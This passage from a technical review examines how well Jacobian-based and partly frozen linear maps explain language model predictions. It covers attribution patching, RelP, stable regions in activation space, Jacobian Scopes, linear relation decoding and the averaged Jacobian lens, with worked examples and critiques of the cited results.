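Interpretability researchers have relied on first-order approximations for changes that are far from tiny. In activation patching, they run a model on one prompt, replace one of its internal activations with the value from another prompt, and record the effect on the output. This requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed as a shortcut, estimates the effects for all components from two forward passes and one backward pass:

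$$\text{estimated effect} = \big(n(x_{\text{patch}}) - n(x_{\text{original}})\big)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}.$$

Here $n(x)$ is the activation of a component on prompt $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that summarises the output, such as the difference between the scores of two possible answers. The gradient is computed on the original prompt, so the formula multiplies the Jacobian at that prompt by whatever change in activation the second prompt produces.

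A linear approximation clearly fails when the softmax is saturated, meaning that it gives nearly all the weight to a single token. In the two-token lookup, with values of $+1$ and $-1$, the problem already appeared at a score difference of 4. If the first token's score is 8 higher on one prompt and the second's is 8 higher on the other, the output falls by 1.999, but attribution patching estimates a fall of 0.011, about half a percent of the true effect.

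Attribution patching can also overestimate an effect. If the scores are equal on the original prompt, the output is 0 and its slope is 0.5. For a replacement that raises the difference to 8, attribution patching predicts a rise of 4, four times the true rise of 0.999. In general, the softmax's Jacobian is $\text{diag}(w) - ww^\top$ for weights $w$, which is zero when one weight is 1 and the others are 0. The attention weights in the model that Jaca and colleagues studied were mostly less extreme. Their entropy, which is 0 when one token gets all the weight, was 40–80% of its maximum across heads and layers. But researchers often want to explain the heads that attend mostly to one specific token.

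Kramár and colleagues introduced a refinement called AtP* in 2024. A more general remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the two activations, as integrated gradients does. In the example with a difference of 8, averaging ten evenly spaced gradients gives an estimated fall of 1.998, which is almost exactly right, but it requires ten backward passes.

### Do frozen maps predict replacements better?

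Another remedy keeps the single backward pass but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) multiply the change in activation by this coefficient. To compute it, they freeze the normalisation factors and the gates inside GELU and Swish by detaching them before differentiating, much as Golden does. Where an MLP multiplies two branches, they halve the gradient, which is the equal split described earlier. They leave attention unchanged, so its weights vary as they do in the ordinary gradient, and the resulting map is part frozen and part tangent.

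They tested it on sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Mary". The second prompt of each pair swapped the two names. Over 100 pairs, they calculated the Pearson correlation between each method's estimates and the measured effects of activation patching. The table lists the correlation for attribution patching first and the one for RelP second.

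| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.51, 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.72, 0.98 |
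| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Replacements are large changes, so the gradient can do worse even though it correctly describes small changes and the frozen terms do not. Freezing the normalisation factor should help when the old and new vectors have the same length, because they then have the same root mean square and the frozen factor is right for both.

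When the input to RMSNorm changes from $(3, 4)$ to $(5, 0)$, which has the same length, the output changes by $(0.57, -1.13)$. The frozen map gives exactly this change, whereas the Jacobian gives $(0.91, -0.68)$. Activations at the same position in two similar prompts may well have similar lengths, and the frozen normalisation factor would then be nearly right even if the activations were far apart. Ali and colleagues' earlier tests fit this explanation, since freezing normalisation improved their results far more than freezing attention did.

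Freezing the gates is less certain to help. If the input to Swish goes from 2 to $-2$, the output falls by 2. The frozen map predicts a fall of 3.52 and the derivative a fall of 4.36, so both are poor but the frozen map is closer. If the input goes from 2 to 4, the output rises by 2.17, and the derivative's estimate of 2.18 is much better than the frozen map's 1.76. Similarly, halving the gradient of a product gives the right answer when a replacement sets both factors to zero, but half the right answer when both change slightly. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues don't report how much each rule contributed, so we can only guess which one produced the improvement.

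The correlations also don't measure scale, so a method whose estimates were all ten times too large would still score 1. A few extreme values can also strongly influence them, which may partly explain the very low figures for MLP outputs. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP acts as an extension of the embedding, and attribution patching does particularly badly there. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, no correlation for RelP exceeded 0.62. The results support using a partly frozen map to find the components that matter for a replacement, but they are weak evidence that it can predict how much the output will change.

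In a second experiment, on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP found sets of components that reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those found with integrated gradients. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten steps.

### Flat regions and sharp transitions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved one activation gradually towards another instead of replacing it outright. They took the last-token activations $A$ and $B$ that two prompts produce after the first layer, and ran the rest of the model on 50 mixtures of the two, $A + \alpha(B - A)$, with $\alpha$ going from 0 to 1. For each mixture, they measured how far the output embedding was from its value at $\alpha = 0$, as a fraction of that distance at $\alpha = 1$.

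One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in". Along the path between their activations, Qwen2-0.5B's output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For prompts with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a roughly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues infer that activation space contains "stable regions" where the model's output is nearly constant, and that similar prompts tend to share one.

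The models appear to learn these jumps during training. With random weights, the curves were close to straight lines, and they became steeper as training progressed. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the curves were also steeper in larger models of the OLMo and Qwen2 families, up to 7 billion parameters. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models gave similar results, but Gemma models did not. Most of the evidence comes from changes made after the first layer. Changes made after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B produced smoother curves that still had a clear jump.

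These regions are much larger than the polytopes of a ReLU network. Hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign while a path between two dissimilar prompts crossed what looked like a single boundary. The number of gates that flip is therefore a poor guide to how much the output changes. Many small changes in the map can have almost no combined effect, which makes the tiny size of linear regions less of a problem than it seems.

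Inside a flat region, the Jacobian along the path is close to zero, so a first-order approximation correctly predicts almost no change. It predicts the same beyond the region's boundary, where the output is completely different. A saturated softmax causes the same error on a smaller scale. A frozen map has the opposite problem, because it generally predicts a steady change along the path, even where the output stays the same. This could help explain why a partly frozen map can do better on complete replacements even though the Jacobian is more accurate near the start.

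### Jacobian Scopes

One recent method uses the true Jacobian at a single prompt and makes no claim to reproduce the output. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) score each token by how strongly a small change in its embedding could affect some property of the prediction. If $J_t$ is the Jacobian of the output embedding $y$ with respect to token $t$, the score is

$$\text{influence}_t = \|v^\top J_t\|,$$

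where the vector $v$ selects the property. A single backward pass gives the scores for all tokens, so there is no need to compute the full matrices. The score is the largest movement along $v$ that a change of a given small size can cause, in whichever direction the embedding moves. Unlike the shares from a frozen map, the scores don't add up to anything.

The Semantic Scope sets $v$ to the unembedding vector of a chosen word. In one example with a Llama 3.2 model, the prediction that a person is a "liberal" was most sensitive to the word "Columbia", while the prediction "conservative" was most sensitive to "the South".

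The Fisher Scope measures the effect on the whole distribution of next tokens. The usual distance between the old and new distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when nothing changes and positive otherwise, so its first derivative at the prompt is zero. For a small change $\delta$ to token $t$, the leading term is quadratic:

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top J_t^\top F J_t\,\delta, \qquad F = W^\top\big(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W,$$

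where $W$ is the unembedding matrix and $p$ contains the predicted probabilities. The Fisher Scope takes for $v$ the direction in which $F$ is largest, because moving $y$ that way alters the probabilities most. Only the Jacobian of the network appears in the formula, so its curvature doesn't matter for changes this small.

The Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself to find which tokens affect its length, since a longer output embedding gives more confident predictions. In a model that ends in RMSNorm, that length would hardly vary without the learned factors, so this Scope depends on how those factors weight different entries of the vector.

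Liu and colleagues tested the scores under large changes by setting the embeddings of the 5%, 10% or 20% highest-scoring tokens to zero and recording how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. On passages from LAMBADA, a test of long-range comprehension, the combined score for Llama 3.2 3B was $-0.23$ for random tokens, $-1.12$ for gradient times input and $-1.17$ for the Fisher Scope, where lower is better. Across six models and two datasets, the best Scope beat the best older method significantly in 10 of 12 cases. This comparison slightly favours the Scopes, because it uses the best of three Scopes but of only two serious competitors. In one of the other two cases, a translation task with Gemma-3 4B, integrated gradients did clearly better, scoring $-1.34$ against $-1.20$ for the best Scope.

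Every gradient method beat random choice in all 12 cases. The margin was usually much larger than the differences between the methods, although integrated gradients was sometimes far behind the rest. Local sensitivity is therefore a useful guide to which tokens matter, even for changes that take the model far from the original prompt. But the test checks only the ranking of tokens, and Liu and colleagues describe their scores as valid in the linear neighbourhood of the input.

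### The size of the region

None of these results shows how far from an input a linear approximation of a whole language model stays accurate. Patrawala and colleagues report an error, but only for one layer and a change of a tenth of the previous layer's contribution. Jaca and colleagues found proportional growth across many layers, but for changes whose sizes were chosen to keep the next token the same. For replacements of whole activations, the evidence consists of correlations and rankings. It seems reasonable to trust the Jacobian as a measure of how sensitive a prediction is at a given prompt, to use either kind of map to choose which edits to try, and to run the model to find out what an edit does.

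The three kinds of experiment also use different units: a fraction of a layer's contribution, a length in embedding space, and a fraction of the path between two prompts. The last is the most useful for explaining a prediction, because it measures a change against a real alternative. The Jacobian for the Marin prompt would be impressive if it stayed accurate for half of the way from "bridge" to "tunnel", but of little use for predicting the effect of any real edit if it failed after a hundredth of the way.

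None of the studies discussed here measures the error of the whole model's first-order approximation along such a path. Automatic differentiation can multiply the Jacobian by the direction $B - A$ in roughly the time of a few forward passes, and this one product gives the prediction for every point on the path. These predictions could be compared with the outputs from Janiak and colleagues' 50 runs per pair. Repeating the calculation with the gates and attention weights detached would give the frozen map's error on the same path and show where each map stops being useful. The comparison would be most informative for large models, because the transitions between flat regions became sharper as models grew.

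## From maps for single inputs to an account of the model

An input-specific map describes a single prediction. Golden proposes to build a more general understanding of a model from the maps of many prompts. This can work only if the maps share something that is easier to describe than the maps themselves.

### The size of the collection

Llama 3.2 3B represents each token as a vector of 3,072 numbers, so the matrices behind one prediction from an eight-token prompt contain $8 \times 3{,}072^2$, or about 75 million, numbers. The model has about 3.2 billion weights, so the matrices for 43 such prompts contain more numbers than the model does. Unlike those matrices, the weights also determine the map for every other prompt.

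Low rank makes the list shorter. Keeping only the strongest pair of directions for each token takes 6,145 numbers per token, or about 49,000 for the whole prompt. The list then takes about 65,000 prompts to exceed the model's parameter count. But compressing each map separately doesn't show how the maps are related. Someone who has studied the map for "The bridge out of Marin is the" still can't say how it changes when "tunnel" replaces "bridge". Studying a thousand maps helps predict the next one only if maps for different prompts resemble each other or vary in some regular way.

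### How alike Jacobians are

The studies that compare maps use ordinary Jacobians of single layers, so they are only indirect evidence about Golden's frozen maps of whole models. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, computed Jacobians for the blocks of more than 30 open models, leaving out the residual connection. To compare two Jacobians $J$ and $J'$, they took the $K$ strongest input and output directions of $J'$ and checked whether $J$ pairs them up in the same way:

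$$A = U_K'^\top J\, V_K', \qquad \text{coupling} = 1 - \frac{\|A - S_K\|_F}{s_1 + \dots + s_K}.$$

Here $S_K$ is the diagonal matrix of the $K$ largest singular values of $J$, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose $J$ multiplies the first axis by 10 and the second by 1, and $K = 1$. If $J'$ is also strongest along the first axis, the coupling is 1. If $J'$ is strongest along the second axis, $A$ is 1 instead of 10 and the coupling is 0.1. The singular values of $J'$ don't enter the formula, so two fully coupled maps can differ tenfold in strength.

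On the prompt "What is the capital of France? The capital is", Aubry and colleagues found that neighbouring blocks shared their strongest directions in trained models but not in untrained ones. Jacobians that describe how a token affects its own position were also strongly coupled across tokens. For Jacobians that describe how one token affects another, the strength of the coupling varied from pair to pair.

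This coupling between layers helps explain Golden's finding that the stable rank of the cumulative map falls with depth. Multiplying the layers' matrices favours a few directions, most strongly when the layers share them. Untrained models show no coupling, so training probably causes part of the decline.

Coupling compares layers and tokens within one prompt. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, compared different prompts, because they wanted to steer a model with Jacobians computed in advance instead of recomputing them for every input. They sampled 50 Jacobians for each layer of Gemma-2-2B, each describing how one block transforms the last token's activation. For two Jacobians $W$ and $X$, they took the $m$ largest singular values and the matching output directions and computed

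$$\text{sim}_m(W, X) = \frac{\big\|(U_W \Sigma_W)^\top\, U_X \Sigma_X\big\|_*}{\|\Sigma_W\|_F\, \|\Sigma_X\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. With $m = 1$, this is the cosine of the angle between the two strongest output directions (ignoring sign), so a similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees and 0.5 to one of 60 degrees.

For unrelated prompts, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, such as clouds, it was more even across layers, at around 0.5 in the middle ones. Skifstad and colleagues call this result "local linearity", using the phrase in another sense, to mean that the Jacobians at different activations agree.

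The measure covers only the leading directions because, if $m$ were as large as the whole space, any two sets of directions would span the same space and the score would give little information about how the maps differ. But this leaves out most of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. Suppose ten singular values are 10 and the rest are about 1, because the residual connection passes most changes through unaltered. For a random input change, on average more than two thirds of the squared length of the output change then lies in directions that a score with $m = 10$ omits. The residual connection's contribution is the same for every prompt, which makes the full maps more alike, but the score also misses differences between prompts in what the block does to the omitted directions.

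The formula also contains no input directions. If one map copies the first input number to the first output and another copies the second input number there, their similarity is 1 because both write to the same place, but changing the first input changes the output of only one of them. A high score therefore shows that a layer tends to write in the same few directions whatever the prompt, not that one Jacobian can replace another. Scores are lowest in the middle layers, where a shared map would be most useful because much of the processing of a text's meaning seems to happen there.

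### One map for each relation

Prompts come in families, such as "Miles Davis plays the" and "Carol Jantsch plays the". Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a single affine map could serve a whole family. The map's input is a middle-layer activation $s$ at the last token of the person's name, and its output approximates the final activation, from which the model predicts "trumpet" or "tuba". They computed the model's first-order approximation at eight examples and averaged the results:

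$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b, \qquad W = \text{mean}_i\, J_i, \qquad b = \text{mean}_i\,\big[f(s_i) - J_i s_i\big].$$

LRE stands for linear relational embedding, an older name for representing a relation by a matrix. The averaged Jacobian underestimated how much the output changes from one subject to the next, so Hernandez and colleagues multiplied it by $\beta$, a constant greater than 1 that they fixed once for each language model. They attribute the underestimate to layer normalisation, which does not pass on changes of scale. Without the correction, the average output of the examples outweighs the part that depends on the subject, and the map gives much the same answer for every subject. The successful results below therefore come from an adjusted first-order approximation.

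Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly on GPT-J, an early open model, and kept only the facts that the model got right. In 48% of the relations, the map gave the same first token as the model for most subjects. It failed for other relations that the model could answer, including the chief executives of companies. They conclude that superficially similar facts can be stored and retrieved in very different ways. The failures matter for Golden's proposal because each prompt in a failed relation still has an exact input-specific map, but those maps don't combine into one map for the whole relation.

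The affine map succeeds partly because it starts from a middle-layer activation. When Hernandez and colleagues applied the same method to the embedding of the subject's name instead, the agreement dropped sharply. Earlier layers look up facts about Miles Davis and add them to the activation through nonlinear computation. The map describes how the model then picks out the trumpet from these facts, but not how it retrieves them.

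Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, provide further evidence for this reading. On OLMo-3-7B, a map for the capitals of countries agreed with the model 87.5% of the time, and a map for people's fathers 7.5% of the time. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which includes the eight subjects whose Jacobians form the map and the eight used as examples in the prompt; the data set has only 24 countries. They also chose the layer and $\beta$ for each relation using subjects that they then scored. But neither problem could plausibly produce a gap of 80 percentage points.

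To find out why some relations' maps work better than others, they averaged Jacobians for entities of one type in the neutral prompt "{} is known for", which mentions no relation. They multiplied this average by a subject's activation and checked how highly the result ranked the model's answer to each relation's question. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the success of the relation's own map. A relation therefore seems to look linear largely when the answer is already prominent in the subject's activation. When the model wrote freely about its subjects, it named a city's country 96% of the time and a person's father 11% of the time.

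Some of the successes are also easy to achieve. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer about where they studied began with the token "University", so a map could match it without distinguishing one university from another. The map for the gender of a name only has to choose between two answers.

Later research, as Rohweder and colleagues summarise it, suggests even more strongly that linearity is not a fixed property of a relation. A 2025 study by Merullo and others found that the maps work better when subject and object often occur together in the training text. A 2026 study by Valer and others found that the fit varies between models, layers and phrasings of the same question. The variation between phrasings is a problem for anyone who hopes to collect one map per relation, since users can phrase a question in many ways.

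### The Jacobian lens

A team at Anthropic took averaging much further. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averaged over a thousand prompts that resembled ordinary training text. For each layer $\ell$, they took the Jacobians from the activation $h_t$ at every position $t$ to the final activation $y_s$ at that position and every later one, and averaged them all:

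$$J_\ell = \text{mean}_{\,\text{prompts},\; s \geq t}\; \frac{\partial y_s}{\partial h_t}.$$

The result is one matrix per layer, regardless of how many prompts were used to produce it. For a model the size of Llama 3.2 3B, that would be 28 matrices containing 264 million numbers in total, or about 8% of the number of weights in the model.

The Jacobian lens reads an activation by multiplying it by $J_\ell$, normalising the product and applying the unembedding matrix, which gives a ranked list of words. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Unlike the relation maps, the Jacobian lens has no constant term, so it doesn't approximate the model's output and isn't meant to. A Jacobian from one prompt combines an activation's general effect on what the model is likely to say with effects specific to that prompt. Averaging over prompts is meant to keep only the general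 effect.

In one example, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. At a token in the middle of the sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine" and then "seven", although the model wrote none of these words. The lists were mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. The readings stayed qualitatively the same when they froze the attention patterns while computing the Jacobians, which suggests that much of the information the lens detects travels through the values in attention, which a frozen map preserves.

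A plausible list of words doesn't prove that the model uses the directions behind it, so Gurnee and colleagues tested this by changing the activations. In one test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. They measured how much of the activation lay along the lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby", swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. If those vectors were the first two axes, the activation $(3,\ 0.5,\ 2)$ would become $(0.5,\ 3,\ 2)$. The model then answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

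They also checked whether any direction related to rugby would have done as well. They recorded the activation that the model produces when someone asks about a concept, and split it into its best approximation by 16 lens vectors and the remainder. The approximation typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, yet swapping along it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder at equal strength. When they prevented the remainder from changing the lens directions in later layers, its effect fell to zero. From these and other experiments, they argue that the lens directions play a role like that of the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness.

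These interventions are much better evidence than exact reconstruction, because they could have failed. They test whether a small set of directions controls the model's reports, not whether the matrix $J_\ell$ correctly predicts how a given prompt's output responds to a given change. Because $J_\ell$ is an average, there are good reasons to doubt that it could predict this.

### Which directions survive the average

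The average of several matrices may not behave like any of them. For example, if one map multiplies the first axis by 10 and the second by 1, and another does the reverse, each has a stable rank of 1.01. Their average multiplies both axes by 5.5 and has a stable rank of 2, so it loses the low stable rank that both maps share. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) make this argument in general in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* and illustrate it with Jacobians from four open models, including Llama-3.2-3B. For each model, they computed 768 Jacobians on text ranging from Swahili encyclopedia articles to recipes, and compared their singular values and directions with those of the average.

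They then derived which directions an average favours. For a small change along a direction $v$, the strength of the averaged response is a product of three factors:

$$\|J_\ell\, v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the response at a single later position in a single prompt. The other factors lie between 0 and 1. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is high if the response points the same way at all later positions, as one might expect for the topic of a document, and low if it changes from word to word, as for parts of speech. The context coherence $\rho_c$ is high if the response is the same in different prompts. If a change moves the output by $+1$ in three quarters of prompts and by $-1$ in the rest, the average response is 0.5 and the average size is 1, so $\rho_c$ is 0.5. With an even split, the average response is 0, so the direction does not appear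 in the lens even if its effect in each prompt is large.

This theory accounts for several of Anthropic's observations. A concept that the model keeps active while copying a sentence has a steady influence across many positions, so the lens should pick it up. None of the three factors depends on how much activations vary along a direction, which helps explain why the lens directions hold so little of the variance. The theory also implies that the lens will miss effects that depend on the wording of the question, as in the banana example, because averaging over prompts tends to cancel them.

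Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) express a similar reservation about Gemma-2-2B in *Shaped SAEs*. They find that the singular values of the model's averaged Jacobian at layer 12 fall off quickly, so a few directions account for most of the average effect, but they warn that the weak directions may still matter in some contexts. Low rank is therefore even harder to interpret in an average than in the map for one prompt, because a direction that is weak on average may have little effect on any prompt, or its effects may cancel across prompts.

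Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory only on toy models, two-layer transformers trained to predict sequences generated by three hidden variables. They set how long each variable persisted, how quickly it changed and how much its effect depended on context, and the lens ranked the variables largely as predicted. Their definition also averages only over later positions, whereas Anthropic's includes the current one, and this omission may matter. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, found that much of the strength of the Jacobians in Qwen3-8B comes from each position's effect on itself, especially in later layers. Removing the terms for this effect made the lens worse at both anticipating the next token and showing intermediate concepts.

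Yan and colleagues offer a more optimistic theory of the lens. Suppose someone wants the affine map that comes closest to a function $f$ over a whole collection of activations $h$. Least squares gives the slope $\text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$. By a result known as Stein's lemma, this equals the average Jacobian if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_f(h)\big] = \text{Cov}\big(f(h), h\big)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

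For example, if $f(x) = x^3$ and $x$ is a standard Gaussian, the average derivative and the least-squares slope are both 3. On this reading, the lens is close to the best linear summary of the rest of the network.

Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, because a few entries are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. To see the effect on the same function, suppose 90% of the inputs come from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and 10% from one with a standard deviation of 10. The average derivative is then 32.7, but the least-squares slope is 275, because the rare large inputs dominate the fit. This example exaggerates the problem, because few parts of a transformer grow as fast as a cube. Yan and colleagues allow for the problem by deriving an exact expression for the gap between the two slopes. They report that this gap and the error from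 curvature both shrink in later layers of Qwen3-8B. However, their estimate of the total error adds a squared error in the output to a squared difference between slopes. These have different units unless the activations have first been rescaled to unit variance in every direction.

The Gaussian reading also doesn't account for the final activation's dependence on the activations at all earlier positions, which are correlated. "Marin" influences both the activation at the last "the" and, by other routes, the prediction. A least-squares fit from that one activation includes the effects of everything correlated with it, whereas the Jacobian holds the other positions fixed. The two would differ even if every activation were Gaussian. Gurnee and colleagues observed something like this in practice. The tuned lens, which fits an affine map to match the model's outputs, tended to show the final answer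 where the Jacobian lens showed the intermediate steps. So the average Jacobian is probably useful because it isn't the best linear predictor of the output.

A plain average of the Jacobians may not be the best one to use. When Yan and colleagues kept only the 20% of position pairs with the strongest Jacobians, their score for finding intermediate concepts rose from 18.7 to 22.1. Keeping only the top 1% lowered it to 16.5. These results fit the suspicion that a plain average mixes informative maps with many that add noise. However, they tested only one model, with a lens built from 200 texts, and they describe the work as unfinished.

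### Outside the data

Any summary of many maps depends on which inputs it summarises. For $f(x) = x^3$, the best linear fit has a slope of 3 if the inputs have a standard deviation of 1 and a slope of 300 if it is 10. The first fit describes the function well on inputs like those it was fitted to and very badly on larger ones, but this can't be seen from the fit alone.

Rohweder and colleagues encountered this dependence in a version of their method that compares each subject with a set of reference subjects. For the same model and the same French person, the comparison emphasises that the person is French when the reference subjects are Spanish, but suppresses this fact when they are also French. With French reference subjects, the method becomes worse at recovering the model's answers about native language.

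The two-token lookup shows how a simplified model can match the real one on every available example and still be wrong about the mechanism. If every query in a collection selects the first token, the rule "copy the first token's value" fits as well as the true rule, which compares queries with keys. The frozen maps from such a collection would all agree, and their average would have a low error, but the rule fails on any prompt whose query selects the second token. A real example is Luger and colleagues' attention head for years, whose apparent rule broke down after 1986.

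More prompts of the same kind don't remove this risk, because the simplified model already agrees with the original on them. Prompts on which two candidate rules give different answers are much more informative. For Golden's maps, a modest test could use a single template, such as "The bridge out of Marin is the", with other place names that have the same number of tokens. One could average the detached Jacobians over half of the names, apply the average to the embeddings of the other half, and count how often it predicts the model's next word. Hernandez and colleagues tested their relation maps on new subjects in a similar way, and about half of the maps passed. Changing the wording of the template would then show whether the average had captured something about bridges or only about that sentence.
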